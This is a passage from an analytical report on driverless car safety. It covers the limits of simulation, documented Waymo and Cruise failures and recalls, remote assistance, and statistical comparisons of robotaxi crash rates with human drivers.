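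The largest gap is that a list of human crashes can't contain crashes that only software would cause. Suppose a car prevents 90% of the deaths that human drivers would cause, but a software fault causes one death every 100 million miles. If the human rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the car's rate is about 1.11, slightly worse than the human rate. A replay of human crashes would still show a 90% reduction in deaths.

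### Have simulated crash rates matched real ones?

The obvious way to check a simulation is to predict a driverless taxi service's crash rate before it opens, then compare the prediction with the actual rate. Few public studies, if any, do this. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) uses observed crashes over 56.7 million miles, but compares them with human driving, not with an earlier prediction from simulation.

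Road data from cars that still have safety drivers can also depend on simulation. *Waymo public road safety performance data*, a 2020 study, counts 47 collisions and minor contacts, of which 18 happened and 29 were simulated. The simulations estimated what the car would have done if its safety driver had not taken over. Nobody can check those 29 results directly, because the safety driver changed the outcome.

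Researchers sometimes report a simulated crash rate as a result in its own right. *TeraSim* (2025) gives Autoware, the open-source driving program, a rate of 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, or one every 240 miles, which is more than 2,000 times the rate it gives for an average human driver. The test supplied Autoware's planner with the exact positions of nearby objects, so it left out any crashes that poor perception would cause. A rate this high would be fairly easy to check on the road. If it held, a safety driver would have to prevent about 20 crashes in 4,800 miles. The same check would take about 11 million miles for a car that crashes as rarely as people do.

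### Why Waymo still wants driverless miles

In its August 2026 list of lessons, Waymo wrote that there is no substitute for fully autonomous experience, even after billions of miles in simulation or with human supervision. It explained that driverless operation reveals situations "that humans or simulations might unconsciously smooth over". The 29 simulated contacts show how a human can do this. A safety driver who takes over early may prevent a crash, but also keeps engineers from finding out what the car would have done.

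A simulator leaves out some details of real roads. Waymo updates its simulated streets with what its cars record every day, including changes such as the outdoor seating that appeared in parking spaces in 2020. Until a car or a person reports such a change, the simulator will keep testing the software on the old street. Running more simulated miles won't correct this, because they all use the same model of the street.

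The lesson also suits Waymo commercially. It has far more driverless miles than its American rivals, and the same passage calls improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone a "false summit", which is roughly the route Tesla has taken. Waymo doesn't say how many problems it found through driverless driving that simulation had missed. But few companies have invested as much in simulation or know its shortcomings better, so Waymo's judgement deserves some weight.

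### What simulation can establish

Simulation is most reliable for comparing versions of the software. If a simulator produces three times as many crashes as happen on the road, it might show 60 for the old version and 30 for the new one when the true numbers are 20 and 10, and the developer still picks the better version. The comparison is less reliable if the error affects the versions differently, for instance because the new one relies more on camera images that the simulator draws badly.

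Regression tests need even less from the simulator, since the developer only has to know whether the software can still handle a particular scene. The results do have to be consistent. In the Chandler study, repeated runs of a case never differed in whether the car crashed. The gains on recorded scenes suggest that simulation is also good for practice on known hazards, but engineers still have to check on a track or a road that the new skill carries over.

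Simulation can also make a limited number of real tests more informative. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, run some scenes both on the road and in simulation, and many more in simulation alone. If F is the real result and G the simulated one, such as the closest the car came to a collision, they estimate the average real result as:

average F on the road + β × (average G in the extra simulations − average G in the paired ones)

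The weight β depends on how well the simulated results predict the real ones. If the correlation between them is ρ and the developer runs many extra simulations, it needs about 1 − ρ² times as many real tests as it would without simulation to reach the same precision. A developer that would otherwise need 1,000 real tests needs about 190 if the correlation is 0.9, and about 750 if it is 0.5.

The method doesn't work for fatal crashes if none has happened in the real tests. F is then always zero, so the data show no correlation between F and G, the method sets β to zero, and the estimated death rate is zero whatever happens in the simulator. Luo and colleagues say that rare extremes need separate measurement and are not the focus of their method. A developer could use near misses instead, which are much more common, but would then need real data on how often near misses turn into deaths. Without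 such data, any death rate suggested by simulation remains unproven.

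## Failures on public roads and the restrictions that contain them

Most of the failures regulators have documented involved things familiar to any experienced driver, such as school buses, roadworks, gates and broken traffic lights. Engineers could have simulated nearly all of them, and Waymo had already simulated a flood before one of its cars mishandled a real one.

Much of the detail comes from recall reports. Because a driverless taxi company owns its fleet, it can usually carry out a recall remotely, by sending new software to every car or keeping the cars off certain roads. It often finishes the fix before reporting the recall to NHTSA.

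### A pedestrian under the car

Of these failures, the Cruise crash is the closest to a freak event. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi ran over her and dragged her. In *Automated Driving Isn't Magic and Shouldn't Be Treated as Such*, the industry analyst Sam Abuelsamid (2024) attributes this to a lack of object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. The software had been tracking the woman but lost her when the other car hid her. When she reappeared, it did not connect her with the person it had just tracked and could not classify her in time. It then failed to recognise that the legs sticking out from under the robotaxi belonged to a person.

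The full sequence is very rare, but people disappear behind vehicles all the time, and drivers expect them to come out the other side. An object-level simulator could easily have missed this fault, because in such a simulator the software never loses track of anyone unless engineers choose to hide people behind vehicles. Testing whether the software could recognise a pair of legs would have required simulated sensor signals. Abuelsamid recommends a fixed rule that makes the software keep tracking people it can no longer detect.

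Waymo may have had a similar problem with police officers directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6, 2026, and filed a recall two weeks later.

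### Familiar situations handled wrongly

Between December 2022 and December 2024, Waymo's cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers at least 16 times, without injuring anyone. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to either how the software detected the barrier or how it responded. Waymo had identified the problem before NHTSA began to investigate in May 2024, and the company finished installing better software that December. Testing whether the software detects a thin chain requires realistic sensor signals, but an object-level simulator is enough to test how it responds.

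The school bus failures began with a software update. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the lights are off and the arm is retracted. Waymo had also designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, it changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes infer that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road, which was illegal and dangerous.

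Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and installed a fix on all 3,067 cars between November 5 and 17. By then, police had issued 12 citations. The situation was foreseeable and is easy to simulate. A regression test with a stopped bus should catch a bad update, but only if it includes the right details. A simulated bus that stands still for only a few seconds, or that the software never classifies as trying to move, would not have triggered the fault.

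Waymo cars kept passing stopped school buses after the fix. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a complaint that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended". It describes a recording of a Waymo car passing a stopped bus in Austin while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had failed, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed it.

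The flood failure was an error in decision-making. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Two months earlier, Waymo had presented simulated scenes that included a flooded cul-de-sac. Such a scene is useful only if someone has decided what the car should do in it, and on faster roads Waymo's software could let the car slow down without stopping.

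Waymo's cars have had the most trouble with closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into roadworks. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given higher priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed those priorities and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. It began returning to freeways on June 25.

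Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight more times between October 1 and November 6, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo released another update on November 6. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that another Waymo car tried that week to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco.

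California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the department as calling the repeated incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) adds that Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every other market. At the end of November, Waymo still had no final fix. It reported no collisions or injuries from the October and November incidents.

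These failures are rare per mile. Waymo drives about 50 million miles a quarter, so eight in 37 days is about one per 2.5 million miles of all its driving, or one every 250 years for someone who drives 10,000 miles a year. But unlike human drivers, who usually make mistakes independently, the cars all run nearly the same software, so if one misreads a row of cones, the next may well do so too. That is probably why seven cars made the same mistake on one day in May.

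Engineers can easily simulate cones, and after May they had 13 recorded failures to use as regression tests. The autumn failures suggest that the fix worked on some layouts but not others. Koopman's warning that fixes can fail applies both here and to the school buses.

### Many ordinary problems at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company had adopted this precaution when its fleet was small, and it had worked in smaller power cuts. The Voice of San Francisco reported that the cars managed fairly well at first, but a backlog of requests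 built up in the evening as more of them met dark signals.

Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, cites Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. One car can stop several times, so this is not a count of cars, though other accounts report it as more than 1,500 stalled cars. The city's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) found that at least three cars had obstructed the emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the outage.

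Emergency services also struggled to get the cars moved. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo knew of 62 cars that its roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve, and two more cases in which emergency workers moved a car themselves.

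An example with invented numbers shows how such a queue forms. Suppose 1,000 cars are driving among dark signals and each sends a confirmation request once every ten minutes, for a total of 100 requests a minute. If 70 people each take one minute to answer a request, the queue grows by 30 cars a minute at first. Waiting cars make no new requests, so the queue levels off when the cars still moving make only 70 requests a minute. At that point 700 cars are moving and 300 are standing in the road, and each car waits more than four minutes for its answer. On real streets the delays get worse, because stopped cars block other cars.

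Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software (Fortune, 2025). Power cuts are foreseeable in California, but testing one car at one dark junction would not have revealed the problem. Waymo needed to simulate the whole fleet and the people answering the cars' requests, though the simulation could have been as crude as the example above.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so they hesitate less, and has changed how it staffs and prioritises requests during major incidents.

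| Failure | What the software did | Kind of problem | Foreseeable? | Could a simulator have contained it? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise crash, 2023 | Lost track of a hidden pedestrian, then did not recognise her | Strange event with familiar parts | The parts were | Yes, with people hidden from view and realistic sensor signals | Service suspended, then closed |
| Gates and chains, 2022–24 | Missed the barrier or responded badly | Familiar, handled wrongly | Yes | Yes, with realistic sensor signals for detection | New software |
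| School buses, 2025–26 | Drove on to get out of the bus's way | Familiar, handled wrongly | Yes | Yes | New software, but violations continued |
| Power cut, 2025 | Stopped and waited for confirmation | Ordinary problems all at once | Yes | Only with the fleet and its staff included | Fewer requests, better staffing |
| Flooded road, 2026 | Detected the water, slowed and kept going | Familiar, handled wrongly | Yes | Yes, though water depth is hard to judge | Limits on weather and roads, with a final fix still to come in May |
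| Closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Missed the closure or gave other hazards priority | Familiar, handled wrongly | Yes | Yes | New software twice, then no freeways |
| Officer directing traffic, 2026 | Collided after losing sight of the officer | Familiar, handled wrongly | Yes | Yes, with the officer briefly hidden | New software |

The sample over-represents familiar problems because regulators act on failures that recur. A bizarre event that happened once and hurt nobody might never lead to a recall. Even so, avoiding most of these failures required better decisions about known situations, which a larger collection of strange scenes would not have produced.

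### Making the open road less open

When software can't yet handle a situation, a developer can keep its cars away from it by narrowing the operational design domain. This is much faster than fixing the software. Waymo decided on October 30, 2025, to send out its school bus fix and finished installing it everywhere on November 17. After the flood, it restricted its cars the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads that were likely to flood. The cars then had less need to judge the water themselves, but riders lost service at those times and places.

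Waymo also uses detailed maps as an extra input that works like a memory, so the onboard computer can concentrate on what is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. Because the service covers only mapped streets, the cars rarely meet a junction or bend that the company has not already surveyed. Roadworks are a weak point because they change the road after the company has mapped it. Waymo's June response to the freeway failures included getting better information about planned closures before its cars arrived.

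Waymo's separate onboard check tests each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can reject it. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 15² / (2 × 6), or about 19 metres, to stop. If a planned path would keep the car at that speed until it was 15 metres from a stationary lorry, the check should reject the path, whatever confidence the main software assigns to it. Abuelsamid argues that every driverless system needs this kind of check, and recommends Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules that Mobileye published in 2017.

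These checks work best against errors that arithmetic can reveal. A planned path down an empty freeway lane breaks no physical limit, and it breaks the law only if the lane is closed. If the software fails to detect from the cones that the lane is closed, the check may not reject the path.

When a Level 4 car has no other way to handle a situation, it must stop safely, which engineers call reaching a "minimal risk condition". A car that stops in a junction rather than on the shoulder may obstruct an ambulance. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. For four years, Smith has pushed for SAE International to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He argues that a system that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, may belong at Level 3 instead of Level 4. On that view, many of the cars that stalled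 in San Francisco fell short of the level their operator assigns them.

### How remote assistance works

Remote staff respond to requests from the cars rather than monitoring them, and the driving software can reject their advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives typical one-way signal delays of 0.15 seconds between a car and the company's American centres, and 0.25 seconds for centres abroad. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

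Some staff can do more than advise. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo's US-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes, can move a stopped car. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Interiano (2026) says in a letter to the Senate, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, that nobody can steer or brake Aurora's trucks remotely. If no one answers its request, the truck should still be able to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

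Remote assistance is of little use in the last second before a crash. In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica braked but struck a child, who had minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the remote agent's work began after the impact. The agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

Advice from remote assistants can also be wrong. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up students. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) records that an agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers passed the same bus, and nobody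 was hurt.

The car had requested help because its software was uncertain, so it had little basis for overruling the answer, even though companies say that their software can reject bad advice. It could have treated the two possible mistakes differently, since a wrong "No" could have killed a child and a wrong "Yes" would only have caused a short wait. A car could therefore request a second opinion before it passes anything that looks like a school bus.

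### Staff per car, and whether the task is solved

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The cars drove more than four million miles a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so the cars drove about 340 miles for each hour of remote work. A driver averaging 20 mph would need 17 hours to go that far. These figures rule out the suspicion that people secretly drive the cars most of the time.

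Companies are much less open about how often the cars need help. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven of them, and all seven declined to answer (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). The California data, which came later, show about one assisted stop every 200 miles. If that rate had applied across Waymo's whole fleet in February, each agent would have handled fewer than two stops an hour. Either the staff had a lot of spare time, or the count of stops leaves out much of their work. Both may be true, since a service has to keep people in reserve for sudden surges.

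Markey's office argues that frequent human help undermines the companies' claims about autonomy, and it is right that the public can't assess those claims without knowing how often humans help. Its concerns about the agents' distance from the cars are weaker. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous, but an agent advising a stationary car will usually spend far longer than that working out what is going on. And the agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus was in Michigan, not overseas.

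The companies reply that their cars drive themselves and use people only for context. Aurora compares its remote staff to the dispatchers who support human truck drivers. Human drivers also get help from police officers, road crews and tow trucks. The comparison is reasonable for a truck that sends a query about an unusual road closure and can pull over by itself if nobody replies. It is weaker for a car that waits in a junction for permission to continue, because a licensed driver can get through a dark junction alone.

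The cars must avoid nearly all collisions without help, but they still depend on people for some judgements about unusual scenes and on their developers to keep them away from conditions they can't handle. Waymo has therefore solved a smaller task than the one a human driver performs. The range of conditions its cars drive in can shrink as well as grow, and it shrank when Waymo took them off the freeways.

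Comparing fleet growth with staff growth is one way to tell whether the software is taking over more of the remaining work. At February's ratio, the 20,000 cars that Waymo plans to have by the end of 2027 would need about 470 agents on duty at any time. If Waymo needs far fewer, without longer waits or more mistakes, the cars will have become less dependent on people.

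## Whether driverless cars are now safer than human drivers

Waymo's cars have stalled at dark traffic lights and driven into closed freeway lanes, but few of those failures hurt anyone. Safety researchers usually compare the cars with human drivers by counting injury crashes per mile. By that measure, Waymo's cars do much better than the average driver in the same cities, though the size of the difference depends on how one estimates the human rate.

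### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning real miles with no human driver or safety monitor in the car. The figures come from Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and include crashes that other drivers caused.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
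|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |

The crash counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals allow for chance variation in Waymo's crash counts but assume that the human rates are exact, which is more doubtful.

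Waymo's advantage varies by type of crash. Over this distance, human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while Waymo had 15. Waymo had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers, and 9 with cyclists, compared with 65. The percentage reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes (88 compared with 169), which now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

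The method comes from peer-reviewed work by Waymo's own researchers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano and colleagues applied it to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash, and also found the largest reduction at intersections.

### How Waymo estimates the human rate

Waymo calculates its benchmark for human drivers from state records of crashes and mileage in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If they do a quarter of their driving downtown, they average three crashes per million miles, but if Waymo does three quarters of its driving there, the fair benchmark is five.

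The human benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because Waymo's rate counts each of its own cars that crashes. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles driven, or 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the 1.9 would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad, relative to human drivers, as it is.

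Comparison is also difficult because companies have to report far smaller collisions than human drivers do. NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has required crash reports from operators of automated cars since 2021, originally covered property damage of any amount. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, which are easier to match with human crash data. For serious injuries, it uses the police classification for both its own cars and human drivers.

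Many human crashes never reach the police at all. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo adjusts the human injury rate for this. The last row of the table works like this:

- Waymo: 183 crashes / 271.3 million miles = 0.67 per million miles
- Humans, as reported to police: about 2.56 per million miles
- Humans, corrected: 2.56 / (1 − 0.32) = 3.77 per million miles
- Reduction: 1 − 0.67 / 3.77 = 82%

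Without the correction, the reduction would be 74%. The benchmarks for airbags and serious injuries don't have this correction, so they probably understate the human rates a little.

Waymo's main page used to include a comparison for all police-reported crashes. Waymo (2025) says it removed the comparison because California's police records miss many crashes that cause only property damage. This reason is fair, and the numbers stayed available for download, but the change also took a less flattering result off the page. In an earlier study of 7.1 million miles, Waymo's advantage over human drivers was 80% for injuries but only 55% for police-reported crashes.

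### Checks by insurers and outside researchers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, approached the reporting problem differently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read company reports of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024. They excluded about a quarter, mostly because the software was not driving, the car was not on a public road or the incident did not count as a crash. For each of the rest, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

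Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60–75%. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, though that figure is based on 13 crashes and may be due to chance.

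The weak point is the judgement about which crashes were serious enough to report. Teoh and colleagues considered their method cautious, but company reports mentioned police involvement in 16% of the crashes the researchers had judged too minor to report. If Waymo's crashes followed the same pattern as the whole sample, about 83 of them involved the police in some way. With that count instead of 64, the reduction would be 59%.

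Companies' accounts of crashes can mislead readers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify crashes from every American operator that reports to NHTSA. In 26 cases, data on the point of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The model classified only seven of these that way based on the companies' accounts.

Jang therefore used the contact data to study rear-end crashes. In the more serious ones, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. For human drivers, the two types of crash are equally common. These proportions don't measure how often driverless cars crash per mile, but they are consistent with the rates that Waymo and IIHS report.

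Insurance claims provide different evidence from police reports because they depend on people asking for money. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare Waymo's liability claims with a human baseline drawn from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. Coverager's *Waymo releases new study with Swiss Re* reports that Waymo had nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles. These were 88% and 92% below the human baseline, which implies that human drivers would have had about 75 and 25 over the same distance.

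A claim still leaves room for argument over who was responsible, and two injury claims are very few. Swiss Re was also not fully independent, since Waymo took part in the research. But the reporting differences that affect the crash comparisons would not easily explain this study's results.

### How far the benchmark changes the answer

San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but about 59% of the injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided, because the benchmark crash rate for human drivers is so high there. The table compares the benchmarks with the injury rates that Teoh and colleagues calculated for the wider urban areas from 2021 to 2024.

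| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars | Waymo's human benchmark | Same benchmark, without unreported crashes | IIHS human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.28 |

Once the correction for unreported crashes is removed, the Waymo and IIHS benchmarks are almost identical in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is still more than three times as high. IIHS used an area that includes Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense streets where it drives most. Waymo's approach is better in principle because crowded streets have more crashes per mile, but it makes more than half of the claimed benefit depend on how the company adjusted the figures for one city.

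One test deliberately favors human drivers. It applies the IIHS human rates to Waymo's current mileage without correcting for unreported crashes, but counts every injury that Waymo reported. On this basis, human drivers would have had about 379 injury crashes in the four cities, while Waymo had about 176, or 54% fewer.

When Waymo released its latest figures, it called the data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injury. On the harsh test, Waymo's cars avoided only about 200 injury crashes. The evidence that they have fewer injury crashes than human drivers is very strong, but the figure of 841 is an estimate that could be far from the true number.

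### Other objections to the comparison

Critics can reasonably object that Waymo supplies much of the evidence. NHTSA requires the crash reports and can act against a company that files them wrongly, but Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Even so, Waymo would have to be overstating its mileage more than fivefold to account for the result. At the human benchmark rate, its 183 injury crashes would correspond to about 49 million miles, and it reports 271 million.

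Empty cars are a more serious problem because they have nobody inside to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human ones. When the driverless car had people in it, someone was hurt in 44%. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap between 28% and 66%.

Jang compared injuries per crash, not per mile, so the 42% is not the share of Waymo's advantage that empty cars explain. If all of Waymo's crashes had caused injuries as often as those involving its occupied cars, it would have had about 285 injury crashes, still 72% fewer than the benchmark. Waymo also points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. They deployed 95% less often per mile than those in human-driven cars.

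Teoh and colleagues warn that robotaxis could offset some of their safety benefit by adding traffic. At the rates in the first table, Waymo's cars would have to drive 5.6 miles for each human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes rose. They drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, so they cover roughly two miles for each passenger mile, which is far below that limit. The calculation is less favourable if riders would otherwise have walked or taken a bus.

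The human benchmark is an average that includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. It is the right comparison for predicting what happens when Waymo replaces ordinary driving, but beating it doesn't show that the software is better than a sober, attentive driver. Nobody has good data on how many miles sober, attentive people drive. To match Waymo's cars, they would need an injury rate less than a fifth of the average on Waymo's benchmark, or a little under half the average on the harsh test.

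Waymo's cars are also newer than most people's, with better brakes and safety equipment. To account for this, Swiss Re compared them with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims, so the age of the cars makes little difference.

The comparison covers little severe winter weather, since none of the five areas has much snow. It also doesn't adjust for the time of day, which may understate Waymo's safety. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, and 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes.

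Software changes are harder to assess because Waymo adds all its miles together. The reduction in injury crashes was 80% after 7.1 million miles and, according to Waymo (2026), 82% after more than 220 million. It was still 82% three months later. This suggests that the cars kept their advantage as the service grew, but a cumulative figure changes slowly. If the injury rate had doubled in the latest quarter, the total reduction would have dropped only to about 79%.

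The results also don't cover the cities Waymo has entered most recently, or freeways, where it had its worst trouble in 2026.

### Too few deaths for a firm comparison

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths. It says it hasn't driven far enough to get a statistically significant result, and a rough estimate supports this. Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles outside freeways. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles.

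Waymo has had three crashes that caused serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, not counting any case where it is still waiting for a police report. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time. The much larger drop in serious crashes makes a lower death rate likely, though a rare software fault could still cancel out the gain.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese fleets

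Nobody outside the companies can calculate comparable crash rates for Waymo's rivals. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that American companies must report crashes but not mileage, and that only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. Zoox had ten crashes from 2021 to 2024 that IIHS thought people might have reported to the police. That would be more than twice the human rate if Zoox's cars had driven a million miles, but far below it if they had driven 20 million.

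The same is true of Cruise, whose driverless cars had 41 such crashes before it stopped. IIHS judged that the car was or may have been the main contributor in 22% of them, compared with 16% of Waymo's. These percentages reflect the kind of crashes Cruise's cars had, but not how often they had them.

The people who still supervised Tesla's taxis in mid-2026 could prevent crashes, so even a complete crash record would measure the software and its supervisor together. Figures for privately owned Teslas have the same problem, because their drivers are supposed to watch the road.

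NHTSA's reporting rules don't cover Chinese services such as Baidu's Apollo Go when they operate in China. Comparing them with Waymo would require their driverless mileage, a matching definition of a crash, and human benchmarks for the Chinese streets they use. A low number of reported crashes isn't enough. The result for Waymo therefore can't be extended to driverless cars in general.

### What the cars do better than people

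IIHS's president, David Harkey, said that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". Waymo's record fits that description, since its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than the average person driving on ordinary streets in the areas they serve. This record is for the whole service, including its maps, restrictions and remote staff.

Injury statistics reflect good judgement in an unusual situation only if it prevents a crash. They leave out a Waymo car that passes a stopped school bus if no child is hurt. They also leave out a car that delays an ambulance, even if the patient gets worse on the way to hospital. A human driver who did either would hardly count as superhuman, however few crashes they had.

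Average human drivers are also much more versatile. Someone in San Francisco can take the freeway to the Sierra Nevada and keep driving when it starts to snow. In late November 2026, a Waymo car there couldn't use the freeway, and its service area ended long before the mountains.

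## Whether driving is a counterexample to learning by simulation

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare the development of driverless cars to AlphaZero's self-play. As the cars improved, they could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, which improved them further. They argue that this feedback loop took more than two decades, rather than a few hours as with AlphaZero, because safety limited how much larger each round could be than the last.

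AlphaZero could play at full speed from the start, when its moves were random, but a car that drives terribly can't cover millions of miles a week on real roads to gain experience. Google's cars drove about 10,000 miles a week in 2015, with people ready to take over. In February 2026, Waymo's cars drove more than four million a week without them, a 400-fold increase in about 11 years, or a doubling every 15 months.

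But safety limited only the real driving. In 2015 Google was already simulating three million miles a day, about 2,100 times its real mileage. If those miles had been as instructive as real ones, caution on the road would hardly have mattered. The argument therefore also depends on the simulator being a poor substitute for the road, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe driving as a task that developers can't easily simulate. Harmful errors and imperfect simulation caused the delay together, since developers could have let bad software practise on real streets if its errors had been harmless, or in the simulator if it had been perfect.

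Comparing decades with hours also exaggerates the difference, because the hours cover only AlphaZero's training run, while the decades include all the research, engineering and business that went into the cars. Programmers had worked on chess since about 1950, and a computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997. Gigaflow's training run, the driving equivalent of AlphaZero's few hours, took less than ten days. DeepMind introduced AlphaZero only in December 2017, eight years after Google started work on its cars, so those eight years are poor evidence of what AlphaZero's method can do for driving.

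### Twenty hours at the wheel

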